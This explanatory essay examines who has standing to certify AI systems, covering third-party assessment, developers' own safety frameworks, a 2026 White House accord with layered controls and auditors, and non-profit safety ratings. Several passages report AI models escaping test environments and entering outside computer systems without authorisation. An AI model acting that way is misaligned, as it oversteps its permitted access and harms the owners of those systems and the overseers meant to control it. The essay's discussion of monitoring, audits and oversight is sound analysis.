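# Who has standing to certify AI systems

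## What certification is and what gives a certifier standing

Certification is a third party's written statement that a product, process, organisation or person meets stated requirements. It serves people who have to rely on something they cannot check, such as the wiring behind a tenant's wall. In older industries, certification is so familiar that few people ask who signs the certificate, or by what right. For artificial intelligence (AI), companies, audit firms, campaign groups, standards bodies and governments all issue frameworks, grades, labels and certificates, but no agreed authority decides which of them count.

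Standing to certify AI is an accepted entitlement to issue a certificate or rating that others rely on. *A consumer perspective of AI certification* (Blösser and Weihrauch, 2024) reviewed 16 academic papers on who should certify AI and found no consensus. Several papers proposed that the state do it, one of them through an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. Others favoured commercial auditors, who already have staff and methods and do not profit directly from the AI they examine. Others would leave certification to the AI companies themselves, because outside bodies may lack the expertise and may not keep up with the pace of change. These proposals rest on different grounds (public authority, independence from the maker, and technical knowledge), so an argument for one does little to answer an argument for another.

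### The chain of roles

Suppose a small company sells a program called Sift, which reads job applications and ranks the applicants. A supermarket chain is thinking of buying it and wants some assurance that Sift does not push women or older people down the list.

Somebody first has to turn that wish into criteria that an assessor can check, such as a maximum gap between the rates at which Sift shortlists equally qualified men and women. The criteria could come from an international standards committee, a regulator, a trade association, a charity, the assessor or Sift's own maker. If the criteria cover sex but not age, even a careful assessor can certify Sift while it rejects everyone over fifty.

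The next step is to check whether a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements, which specialists call conformity assessment. BSI, the British national standards body, counts testing, inspection and certification among its functions, and distinguishes assessments by who carries them out. In first-party assessment, the maker checks its own product. In second-party assessment, the buyer checks it, as when the supermarket runs last year's applications through Sift. In third-party assessment, a body that is neither maker nor buyer checks it.

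This vocabulary limits who may certify. The definition of certification on StandardsPortal, a website of the American National Standards Institute, requires a third party and a written assurance. According to a chart on the site, the manufacturer may test, inspect and issue a "supplier's declaration of conformity", and the buyer may test, but neither may certify. In the standard vocabulary, a company that says it has certified its own model has therefore issued a declaration, which may be true but does not carry a third party's assurance.

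Certificates are only one possible product of an assessment. An assessor might instead give Sift a rating, such as a B or 71 out of 100. A rating may mean only that Sift did better than its rivals, not that it meets any requirement. A label is a mark shown to buyers or users, and it may or may not be based on an assessment, since Sift's maker could create its own. Even a proper certificate may not cover what the buyer has in mind. A certificate based on a management-system standard, which is a standard for how an organisation runs its processes, covers the company's meetings, records and lines of responsibility, so Sift could still rank applicants badly.

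The supermarket now has to judge the assessor, and it is hardly better able to do that than to judge Sift. Accreditation exists for this purpose. A higher body, which never examines Sift itself, formally finds that an assessor is competent and impartial for specific tasks. A firm's accreditation to inspect lifts is therefore no evidence that it can test a ranking program. The accreditor may also need someone to vouch for it, but the chain has to end somewhere, whether in a statute, an agreement among accreditors to check one another, or habit.

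The last group involved is those who rely on the result. This includes the supermarket, perhaps its insurer, and a court if a rejected applicant sues. The applicants rely on it too, although they did not choose Sift, will probably never see the certificate, and would suffer most of the harm if it is wrong. A supermarket that mainly wants protection in a lawsuit may be content with a certificate that would not reassure applicants.

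### Four sources of standing

There are four different reasons why the supermarket might defer to Sift's certifier.

Legal delegation means that a parliament or regulator has given the certifier the job. Its certificate then has legal effect whatever anyone thinks of its work, perhaps because the maker cannot legally sell Sift without one. Competence means that the certifier's staff know how ranking programs go wrong and have tests that would catch the faults. Independence means that the certifier has no stake in the verdict. Fees are the obvious threat, but ownership, the hope of repeat business and a public commitment for or against the technology can also bias its judgement. Acceptance by those affected means that the people who must live with the verdict, including applicants and makers, regard the certifier as a proper body to give it.

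A certifier can have any one of these without the others. A ministry's testing office may have full legal authority but no staff who have ever trained a model. Sift's own engineers know more about its faults than any outsider, but they also have the strongest reasons to keep quiet. A campaign group may take no money from the maker but have no access to the program. Blösser and Weihrauch add the case of a government agency that certifies AI the government itself uses, such as in policing, where the law that gives the agency its authority also creates its conflict of interest.

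Sociologists have studied acceptance most closely, under the name of legitimacy. In *Managing Legitimacy*, Suchman (1995) described it as a widely shared perception that an organisation's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms and beliefs of its society, and he distinguished three forms. Pragmatic legitimacy comes from the audience's self-interest, as when the supermarket accepts the certifier because the certificate satisfies its lawyers. Moral legitimacy comes from approval on principle, as when a trade union backs the certifier because it gave applicants a say in the criteria. Cognitive legitimacy comes from familiarity, when people understand what the body is and take it for granted so fully that doing without it would seem odd.

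Twenty-one years later Suchman co-wrote a large review of the field, *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016). The review added regulatory criteria, which correspond to legal delegation, and stressed that different audiences apply criteria that sometimes conflict. It also distinguished organisations that an audience has recently examined and found proper from those the audience accepts without examination, and argued that the latter have more secure legitimacy. A food company that passes its inspections still faces the next one, while a company that shoppers take for granted is not questioned.

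Legitimacy in all these forms is a perception, but a certifier's competence doesn't depend on what people believe. Deephouse and colleagues cite the sociologists Meyer and Rowan, who argued in 1977 that legitimacy shields an organisation from immediate punishment when its technical performance varies. A certifier that everyone takes for granted can therefore do poor work for longer before anyone notices. Acceptance can also matter more than the quality of the offer. Deephouse and colleagues give the example of gamblers who happily buy state lottery tickets but would never bet with a bookmaker, even at much better odds.

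### Authority drawn from markets

Private certifiers without a legal mandate have gained power over companies, and forestry is the best-studied case. Cashore (2002), in *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance*, explains how by distinguishing pragmatic, moral and cognitive legitimacy. He calls such schemes "non-state market-driven" governance. Campaigning organisations write rules for responsible forestry and use the supply chain to press companies to follow them. No state compels a timber company to join, but if it ignores the rules it risks losing customers who want certified wood. Levin, Cashore and Koppell (2009), in *Can Non-State Certification Systems Bolster State-Centered Efforts to Promote Sustainable Development*, list the other features of these schemes: procedures for including many stakeholders and for learning over time, producers and consumers who weigh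 the costs and benefits of joining, and compulsory verification that members comply. The model first appeared in forestry in 1993 and spread to coffee, fisheries, organic food, ecotourism and aquarium species.

However, a certification scheme that draws its authority from the market may have to relax its rules to attract more companies. Bernstein and Cashore (2007), in *Can non-state global governance be legitimate?*, set out a theory of how such schemes grow, which Levin and colleagues summarise in three phases. The first members are companies that already meet most of the standard, together with some that campaigners have shamed or boycotted, and they give the scheme a niche. The companies still outside generally face higher compliance costs, and they will stay out unless certified goods fetch a better price or the scheme relaxes its rules. If the founders refuse to relax them, the industry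 may set up a competing standard, as happened in forestry. The standards may then converge again or stay apart, or governments may regulate. The scheme gains what Bernstein and Cashore call political legitimacy only in the last phase, when business, social and environmental groups all treat it as a proper place to settle disputes.

On this account, a certifier can win acceptance among the companies it certifies by requiring less of them. The number of companies in a scheme is therefore poor evidence of its rigour, and a rapid rise might even be a reason to look at what changed in the rules. Rival standards also let a company pick the one it can most easily meet.

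A system with legal authority can also fall short of what the people affected expected from it. Levin and colleagues describe the Clean Development Mechanism, a system under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 that let rich countries meet part of their emission targets by paying for projects in poorer ones. The mechanism was also supposed to promote sustainable development in the host country, but the treaty left that term undefined, and critics found few such benefits. Environmental organisations responded with the Gold Standard, a private certificate that adds environmental and social criteria and is open only to projects already eligible under the treaty. The Gold Standard had the critics' backing, but it needed the treaty's system, which had the authority of states, to build on. Levin and colleagues argue that the treaty's system in turn gained support because the Gold Standard filled its gaps.

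### Whom consumers would choose

There is little evidence on acceptance in AI itself. The most direct test is the experiment that Blösser and Weihrauch ran alongside their review. They recruited 404 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and matched the sample to the population by age, gender and ethnicity. A pilot study with 302 people had suggested a preference for government. They chose the UK because trust in government was low there by European standards, which would make the same preference harder to dismiss if it appeared.

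Participants watched a 90-second film about AI and read that the certifier would test each AI decision against international standards from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They then considered eight uses of AI, two each in social policy, safety, health and finance, including allocating social housing, predictive policing, reading medical scans and pricing insurance. Each participant judged only one type of certifier and rated from 1 to 7 how much they would approve of it being responsible for certification.

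| Certifier | Participants | Mean approval (1–7) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 100 | 4.79 | 1.25 |
| Non-governmental organisation (NGO) | 102 | 4.47 | 1.42 |
| Commercial third party | 100 | 4.19 | 1.72 |
| The company's own declaration | 102 | 4.17 | 1.76 |

Government scored significantly higher than commercial assessors and self-declaration, but not significantly higher than NGOs (p = 0.461). No other pair of certifiers differed significantly. When Blösser and Weihrauch pooled the two non-profit types and compared them with the two for-profit ones, the non-profits scored higher (4.63 against 4.18). The preference for government over the for-profit certifiers appeared in health and safety but not in social policy or finance.

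The differences are modest: every average is slightly above the midpoint of the scale, and only about 0.6 points separate the highest from the lowest. The oddest result is that an outside auditor tied for the lowest score with a company vouching for itself, even though third-party assessment is meant to be more reliable than the maker's word. Blösser and Weihrauch suspect that participants didn't understand the difference, or assumed that a self-declaring company has an ethics board that does much the same work as an auditor. The data are also consistent with participants understanding the difference but giving little credit to an auditor working for profit.

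These results don't show which certifier would do the job well. Participants all read that the certifier would apply the same OECD standards, and they learned nothing about its staff, methods or access to the system. They rated types of certifier rather than real organisations, because Blösser and Weihrauch dropped named examples such as the audit firm KPMG after the pilot in case participants already had opinions about them. Participants rated their own knowledge of AI at 3.27 out of 7 on average. A high score from such a group measures willingness to defer, and it would have been just as high for a government office that didn't know how to test a model.

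Public trust is still worth measuring. A skilled certifier can't reassure the supermarket's applicants if nobody believes it, and in a democracy, people's consent to the body that judges the systems used on them matters in itself. Trust may also partly reflect past performance. British government agencies already regulate much of health and safety, and Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that people may have taken this as a sign of expertise, though the study did not collect their reasons. The same people might answer differently about another task. In two earlier surveys they cite, one of 2,000 people and one of 6,054, governments ranked among the least trusted bodies to develop AI.

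*Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023), which drew on interviews with 12 people and a survey of 302, found that certification labels can significantly raise trust in AI and willingness to use it, in both high-stakes and low-stakes cases. An unsound label can benefit from this effect too, because a visitor to Sift's website sees the same badge whether the assessor spent three months examining the program or an afternoon reading the brochure. Evidence of the assessor's competence has to come from elsewhere: whether the assessor finds faults planted in a test system, whether two assessors reach the same verdict on the same product, and whether certified products go wrong less often than uncertified ones.

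### Five questions for any certifier

Few AI certifiers have such a record yet. Without one, readers can examine how a scheme is built, and five questions cover most of what matters.

1. Who wrote the criteria? If Sift's maker or its trade association did, the certificate may be accurate and still leave out the fault that worries the applicants. It also matters whether outsiders can read the criteria, and who can change them.

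2. Who chooses and pays the assessor? Under the issuer-pays model the party under assessment does both. The assessor then has a customer to lose, and the maker can go rating shopping, which means seeking several assessments and using only the most favourable.

3. What access and expertise does the assessor have? An assessor who can run Sift on thousands of invented applications, differing only in the applicant's age, can learn things that no amount of paperwork would reveal. Access is of little use to an assessor who does not know what to try, and an expert without access has to take the maker's word.

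4. Who can discipline the assessor? An accreditor might withdraw its recognition, a regulator might impose a fine, or buyers might stop asking for the certificate. Each of these requires that somebody outside can find out that the work was poor, and has a reason to act on it.

5. What recourse follows a wrong certificate? The certifier may have to correct or withdraw it and tell those who relied on it, and it may owe them compensation. The supermarket has a contract with Sift's maker and can sue on it. A rejected applicant has no contract with the maker or the certifier, and may never learn that a program drew up the list.

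## AI developers' own safety frameworks and the 2026 White House accord

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, wrote the first safety criteria for those models. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each document sets up a first-party assessment, in which the developer writes the requirements, tests its own model against them and announces the result. Developers sometimes invite outside testers to help but still decide the result themselves, which makes it a declaration rather than a certificate.

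### How a developer reaches its verdict

An AI developer's safety framework starts with a short list of severe harms, usually including help with biological or chemical weapons and with cyberattacks. For each harm, the developer sets a threshold, the level of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. Its staff test the model before release and often during training. If they judge that the model has reached a threshold, the framework requires the company to add protections, such as tighter security against theft or filters that block dangerous answers, or to withhold the model until it can add them.

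Each step leaves room for judgement. Suppose a developer's threshold is "substantial help" to someone with basic training in biology who wants to make a dangerous pathogen. Its testers ask two groups of volunteers to plan the laboratory work, one with the model and one without. The group with the model scores 45 per cent and the other scores 30. The company has to decide whether a difference of 15 percentage points is substantial, and it may not have settled on a figure before seeing the result. The score also depends on how much effort the testers put into getting the best from the model. With better instructions to the model, or a few extra software tools, the same volunteers might have scored 60. A company in a hurry to release has little reason to spend another month on such testing.

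In May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for weapons-related risk. No outsider could have insisted on this cautious reading, and another company with the same evidence could have announced that its model was below the threshold.

### A promise the company could withdraw

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. In February 2026, the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A serious argument for this change is that a developer that stops alone may lose customers and influence to less careful rivals, who may build the dangerous model anyway. OpenAI had already reserved the right, in April 2025, to adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable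 safeguards.

Even if the argument is right, the change shows how easily a company can alter a criterion it set for itself. Anthropic did not need the agreement of a regulator, a standards committee or the people who had relied on the promise. A statement that Anthropic complies with its own policy also means something different after February 2026 than it did before. Forestry certifiers came under similar pressure to relax their rules, but the campaigners who wrote those rules and the timber companies that followed them were different people with different interests, whereas a frontier developer both writes the rules and follows them.

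### The case for letting developers assess themselves

Developers have advantages as assessors. They can examine a model during training, inspect its internal workings and search the records of what it did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of these companies, reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. The developer's staff also built the system and know where earlier versions failed. President Trump made a similar point in September 2026, when he told journalists that the models were "very complex" and that it was very hard for an outsider to examine them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

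A company can also rewrite its tests in an afternoon when a new danger appears, though it can weaken them just as quickly. Outside auditors have trouble keeping up. Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. Legislators are even slower. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological advance and a lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI.

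Events in 2026 give some support to both sides. Several developers' models got out of their test environments and into outside computer systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered third-party systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. These companies ran the tests and told the public what had gone wrong. An auditor who looked only at released products could have missed the problem, because it arose during testing.

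However, the companies did not always act on what they knew. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times investigation which found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that account is right, people inside OpenAI had the access and expertise to see the danger and warned of it early, but they lacked the power to make the company act. An outside assessor might not have spotted more, but executives would have found it harder to ignore a warning that customers or a regulator could also read.

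### The White House accord

The New York Times published its investigation on 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, so the title does not refer to machines far cleverer than people. Trump signed the accord, as did Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

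The text takes up about a page, under the heading "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company undertakes to set up four layers of controls and audits, whose wording appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026):

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
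2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and sees that the company fixes what they find.

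Banks have long used a similar arrangement, in which the staff who take risks, the staff who check them and the auditors have separate reporting lines. It addresses the failure the New York Times described, because a worried engineer's warning should now be able to reach the board without going through the executive who wants to ship the product. That would be an improvement on a framework that leaves the whole verdict to management.

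The external audit is narrow, because an auditor who checks whether controls operate "as intended" takes the company's intentions as given. For example, a developer might install an alarm to alert staff whenever a model under test connects to the internet, but intend it to cover only its largest models. The auditor could confirm that the alarm works on those models while a smaller one breaks into a hospital's network. The report would be an accurate third-party assessment, but it would use criteria that the developer had written.

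The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish it. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the signatories nevertheless expect the layers to give customers and the public confidence in the technology. A customer who never sees the report has to rely on the company's word, much as before.

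### What "morally binding" leaves open

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it. When asked about misuse, Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could act. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies for deceiving consumers and so is perhaps the most likely agency to act on a broken public promise.

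The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into laws or regulations, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to update standards and best practices. Amodei and Zuckerberg both described the accord as a start. Basu reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated it as complete, declaring that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, dismissed the approach, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the American people bear the consequences of the companies' decisions.

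The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December 2026 the White House's AI task force and the six companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, met and agreed on the following deadlines (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

| What each company agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
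| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The order of these dates is awkward because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has settled the minimum standards for the controls the auditor will examine. A careful auditor could usefully criticise the draft standards during that month, but a company could also choose an auditor who seemed unlikely to object to them. The standards are internal, so the six companies may end up with six versions unless they agree on a common one at their regular meetings. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The board committee could therefore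 meet in January and review compliance without an external report.

Even the auditor's task is unclear. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the companies are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety". The September text refers instead to assessing controls. A company could hire an auditor for either task and say that it had kept its promise, but monitoring model safety would presumably require testing the models, perhaps repeatedly, while an auditor could assess controls from documents and interviews alone.

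### Who counts as an independent auditor

Avani Desai, the chief executive of the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, wrote in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord calls for independent assessments but does not define who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Her example is a firm that accepts a narrow scope, tests within it and issues a favourable report. Customers may read the report as an endorsement of the whole system, even though the biggest risks lay outside the scope. If the firm also helped to design the controls, it is assessing its own work.

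Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so its chief executive has an obvious interest in the remedy she proposes. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent review of the assessors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. Established assurance firms already work under similar rules in other fields, while a new research group with three excellent model testers might struggle with the paperwork. Her interest doesn't make her diagnosis wrong, since the third layer calls for an "independent external auditor or evaluator" but sets no test of independence or skill.

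Desai also acknowledges the limits of her own profession. She says technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance and evidence. She argues that neither background qualifies someone to judge every part of an AI system. She adds that costly audits could shut out smaller developers.

*Frontier AI Auditing* appeared eight months before the accord and gives a much fuller answer. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Auditors would compare a company's practices with regulations and industry best practice as well as with its own framework, and could choose their own measures instead of accepting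 the company's. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

The paper also proposes examining the whole company, including systems used only internally. Testing one model would not reveal that staff had switched off a safeguard or that managers had ignored a warning. To find such problems, auditors would need to interview staff and see training processes, records of decisions and the inner workings of models. The accord does not change how developers currently handle this kind of access. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant it through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

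The paper introduces four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how far they can trust a particular audit. At the lowest level, AAL-1, an auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The paper describes this level as the best of current practice and recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. For the most advanced developers, it recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal, which involves more access, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, for both technical and organisational reasons.

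These levels would make the accord's promise easier to interpret. A company that announced an AAL-1 audit would be admitting that the auditor had taken a good deal on trust, which the term "independent audit" does not reveal. The levels also show that even the best audit feasible in December 2026 might not catch a developer that set out to deceive its auditor.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues ask for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor. These rules leave in place the main tie between the two, which is the fee that developers pay auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine,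 but until the fee is replaced, the other safeguards have to counteract its influence.

An "auditor of auditors" would discipline the auditors. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US body that supervises the auditors of listed companies. It would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. This would add legal authority to the auditors' technical knowledge and give someone outside the company a reason to notice poor work. The accord has no equivalent. If an auditor under the accord misses a serious fault, only the developer has a clear means of punishing it, and the developer may have been satisfied with the report.

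The paper also uses AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI systems. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and openness of third-party evaluations. A small evaluator that depends on a developer's cooperation can cite this common minimum in negotiations instead of arguing for better terms on its own. However, evaluators wrote the standard for evaluators, and the people who rely on their reports may want more than the minimum.

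*Frontier AI Auditing* also comes from interested parties. Brundage works at AVERI, a non-profit that promotes this kind of auditing. His co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI models; the AI Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and certification; and UL Solutions, a commercial testing and certification firm. Several of these organisations could gain work, money or influence if the proposal succeeded. No author lists an affiliation with a frontier developer, which left them freer to demand access but also means that the developers have not agreed to give it. Not every author endorses every claim, so the number of authors is weaker evidence of consensus than it appears.

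Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework sets conditions for outside evaluators and raises the idea of pooled funding. Pooling could loosen the financial tie between evaluators and developers that Brundage and colleagues worry about. If developers paid into a common fund and a separate body assigned the evaluators, an evaluator who brought one company bad news would not lose that company's fee. The evaluators would still depend on the industry's money, though, and whoever ran the fund could favour the more agreeable ones. Anthropic knows better than most outsiders what a useful evaluation of its models would require. It also has a direct stake in the conditions, because it would be one of the companies evaluated and the accord requires it to hire its own auditor by the end of the year.

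## Published grades from groups no one appointed

Some organisations rate AI companies without a contract or invitation from them. They use what the companies publish and what anyone with an ordinary account can test. They release the results as ratings rather than certificates, whether or not the companies like them.

### What each group grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the broadest scope. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition in July 2026. The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing, and "existential safety", which means preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The indicators include controlled trials of how much a model helps people do harm, and protection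 for staff who report concerns.

Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. No company got higher than a D+ for existential safety. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping their promises to pause.

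The letter grades exaggerate some differences in score and hide others. On the index's numerical scale, a C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI's 2.28 became a C, down from a C+ in the previous edition. Google DeepMind also got a C, with a score of 2.01.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, examines only the safety frameworks that developers publish. It scores each one on 65 criteria, which cover how the company identifies, measures and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), 0 per cent means the framework does not mention a principle, and 100 per cent means the company has carried it out in an exemplary way. In July 2025 Anthropic scored 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18, and SaferAI rated none of them better than "weak". It has since revised its ratings, most recently in July 2026.

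A wider scoring of 12 companies' frameworks, based on the same approach, found a median of 18 per cent. It also found that a company could reach 54 per cent by copying every good practice already in use at any of its rivals, so the low scores do not necessarily mean that the criteria are unrealistic.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, on how much they disclose. It covered 13 companies and used 100 indicators (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The average score was 40 out of 100. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) calls this a significant fall from the year before, but the researchers had also made several indicators harder to satisfy, which may explain part of the fall. xAI and Midjourney,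 which makes an image generator, scored 14 each. *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that neither shares any information about its training data, its models' risks or its efforts to reduce them. Because the index rewards disclosure, a company that openly describes a mediocre safety programme can outscore one that runs a good programme in private.

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises parents on films, games and technology, rates products rather than companies. In May 2026 it launched the Youth AI Safety Institute, modelled on the independent crash tests that let buyers compare cars (Common Sense Media, 2026). The institute's testers pose as curious, vulnerable or provocative teenagers and, where possible, use accounts with child protections switched on. According to the institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, they judge each product on eight principles,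 such as fairness and the responsible use of data, and rate its risk on a five-level scale from minimal to unacceptable. They pay special attention to harms that could kill or permanently injure a child, such as help with suicide or disordered eating. If one of these happens often enough, it determines the overall rating, however well the product does elsewhere.

The newest of these ratings, from 7 October 2026, is for ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that OpenAI launched in August. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rates it an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. The testers ran a full set of prompts in July and early August, before the launch, and repeated them on the same kinds of account afterwards, more than 4,000 prompts in all. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay after the launch. But it failed to refer a teenager to crisis support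 in more than one in four of the cases where the testers thought it should have, and it fell below the institute's 95 per cent threshold on three of the five severe harms.

Such ratings keep appearing. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another index on 1 December. It combines five tests of whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

### Graders, evidence and money

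Seven outside experts grade the companies for the Future of Life Institute. They include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The institute's staff collect the evidence, mostly from company documents, research papers, news reports and public safety benchmarks, and send each expert the domains that suit their expertise. The experts give each company a letter grade for each of those domains and decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades into a score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores into an overall score.

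It publishes the evidence, so an outsider can check, for example, whether a company has a whistleblowing policy. But it keeps each expert's grades confidential. Two Cs have the same average as an A and an F, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed.

The institute chose the experts partly for their lack of conflicts of interest, but several have strong public views on AI. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which campaigns for regulation, and David Krueger initiated a well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Some of the criteria also reward agreement with the raters. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and another records whether the company answered the institute's own survey. A reader who thinks such a ban unwise has reason to discount the first indicator, and can do so because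 the institute publishes its indicators.

University researchers produce the transparency index, and their independence has limits too. Wan and colleagues disclose that Kevin Klyman, one of the two lead authors, took a job in October 2025 at Google, one of the companies in the index. The team had finalised the scores before then, and a colleague reviewed his work. The cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues proposed for paid auditors would address the same problem.

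None of these groups charges companies for grades, but some of the money behind them comes from companies they rate. *We're crash-testing AI* lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest among the Youth AI Safety Institute's funders, alongside private donors and family foundations. In January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) also joined OpenAI in backing a California ballot measure on children's use of AI. A donor does not buy a particular rating or set its scope, as a paying client might, but can stop giving. So far the ratings don't look like favours to donors. Anthropic's Claude got a moderate rating in March, two months before Common Sense announced support from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, and ChatGPT got the worst possible rating five months after that announcement.

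The Future of Life Institute also relies on donations. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and it now gives his company xAI a failing grade. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made a much larger gift in 2021.

### The same companies side by side

Five large American developers appear in most of these ratings.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, overall, July 2026 | SaferAI, July 2025 | Youth AI Safety Institute and Common Sense Media, risk to young people |
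|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% | Claude: moderate |
| OpenAI | C | 33% | ChatGPT for Teens: unacceptable |
| Google | C | 20% | AI in Google Search: unacceptable; Gemini for under-13s: high |
| Meta | D+ | 22% | Meta AI: unacceptable |
| xAI | F | 18% | Grok: unacceptable |

Anthropic does best in every column, and xAI comes last or joint last. xAI also ties for last in the transparency index. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the ratings share some material. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for safety frameworks, although its own experts did the grading. If SaferAI had missed a weakness in Anthropic's framework, the institute's experts could easily have missed it too.

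The order changes in the middle of the table. SaferAI put Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, and a year later the Future of Life Institute put Google DeepMind well above Meta. Both companies had updated their frameworks in between, so the raters may not have disagreed. OpenAI's results differ more sharply, since it comes second in two columns but its product for teenagers has the same rating as xAI's Grok.

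### Why ratings diverge

Investors have had the same trouble for years with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) record. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six of these ratings. The average correlation between pairs of raters was about 0.54, where 1 means that two raters' scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 means that their scores are unrelated. A company could therefore score well with one rater and only moderately with another.

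They traced the disagreement to three causes. Raters differ in scope when one counts something that another leaves out, such as lobbying. They differ in measurement when they judge the same thing by different evidence, such as when one assesses the treatment of workers by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. They differ in weight when they disagree about how much each thing matters. Measurement accounted for 56 per cent of the divergence, scope for 38 and weight for only 6.

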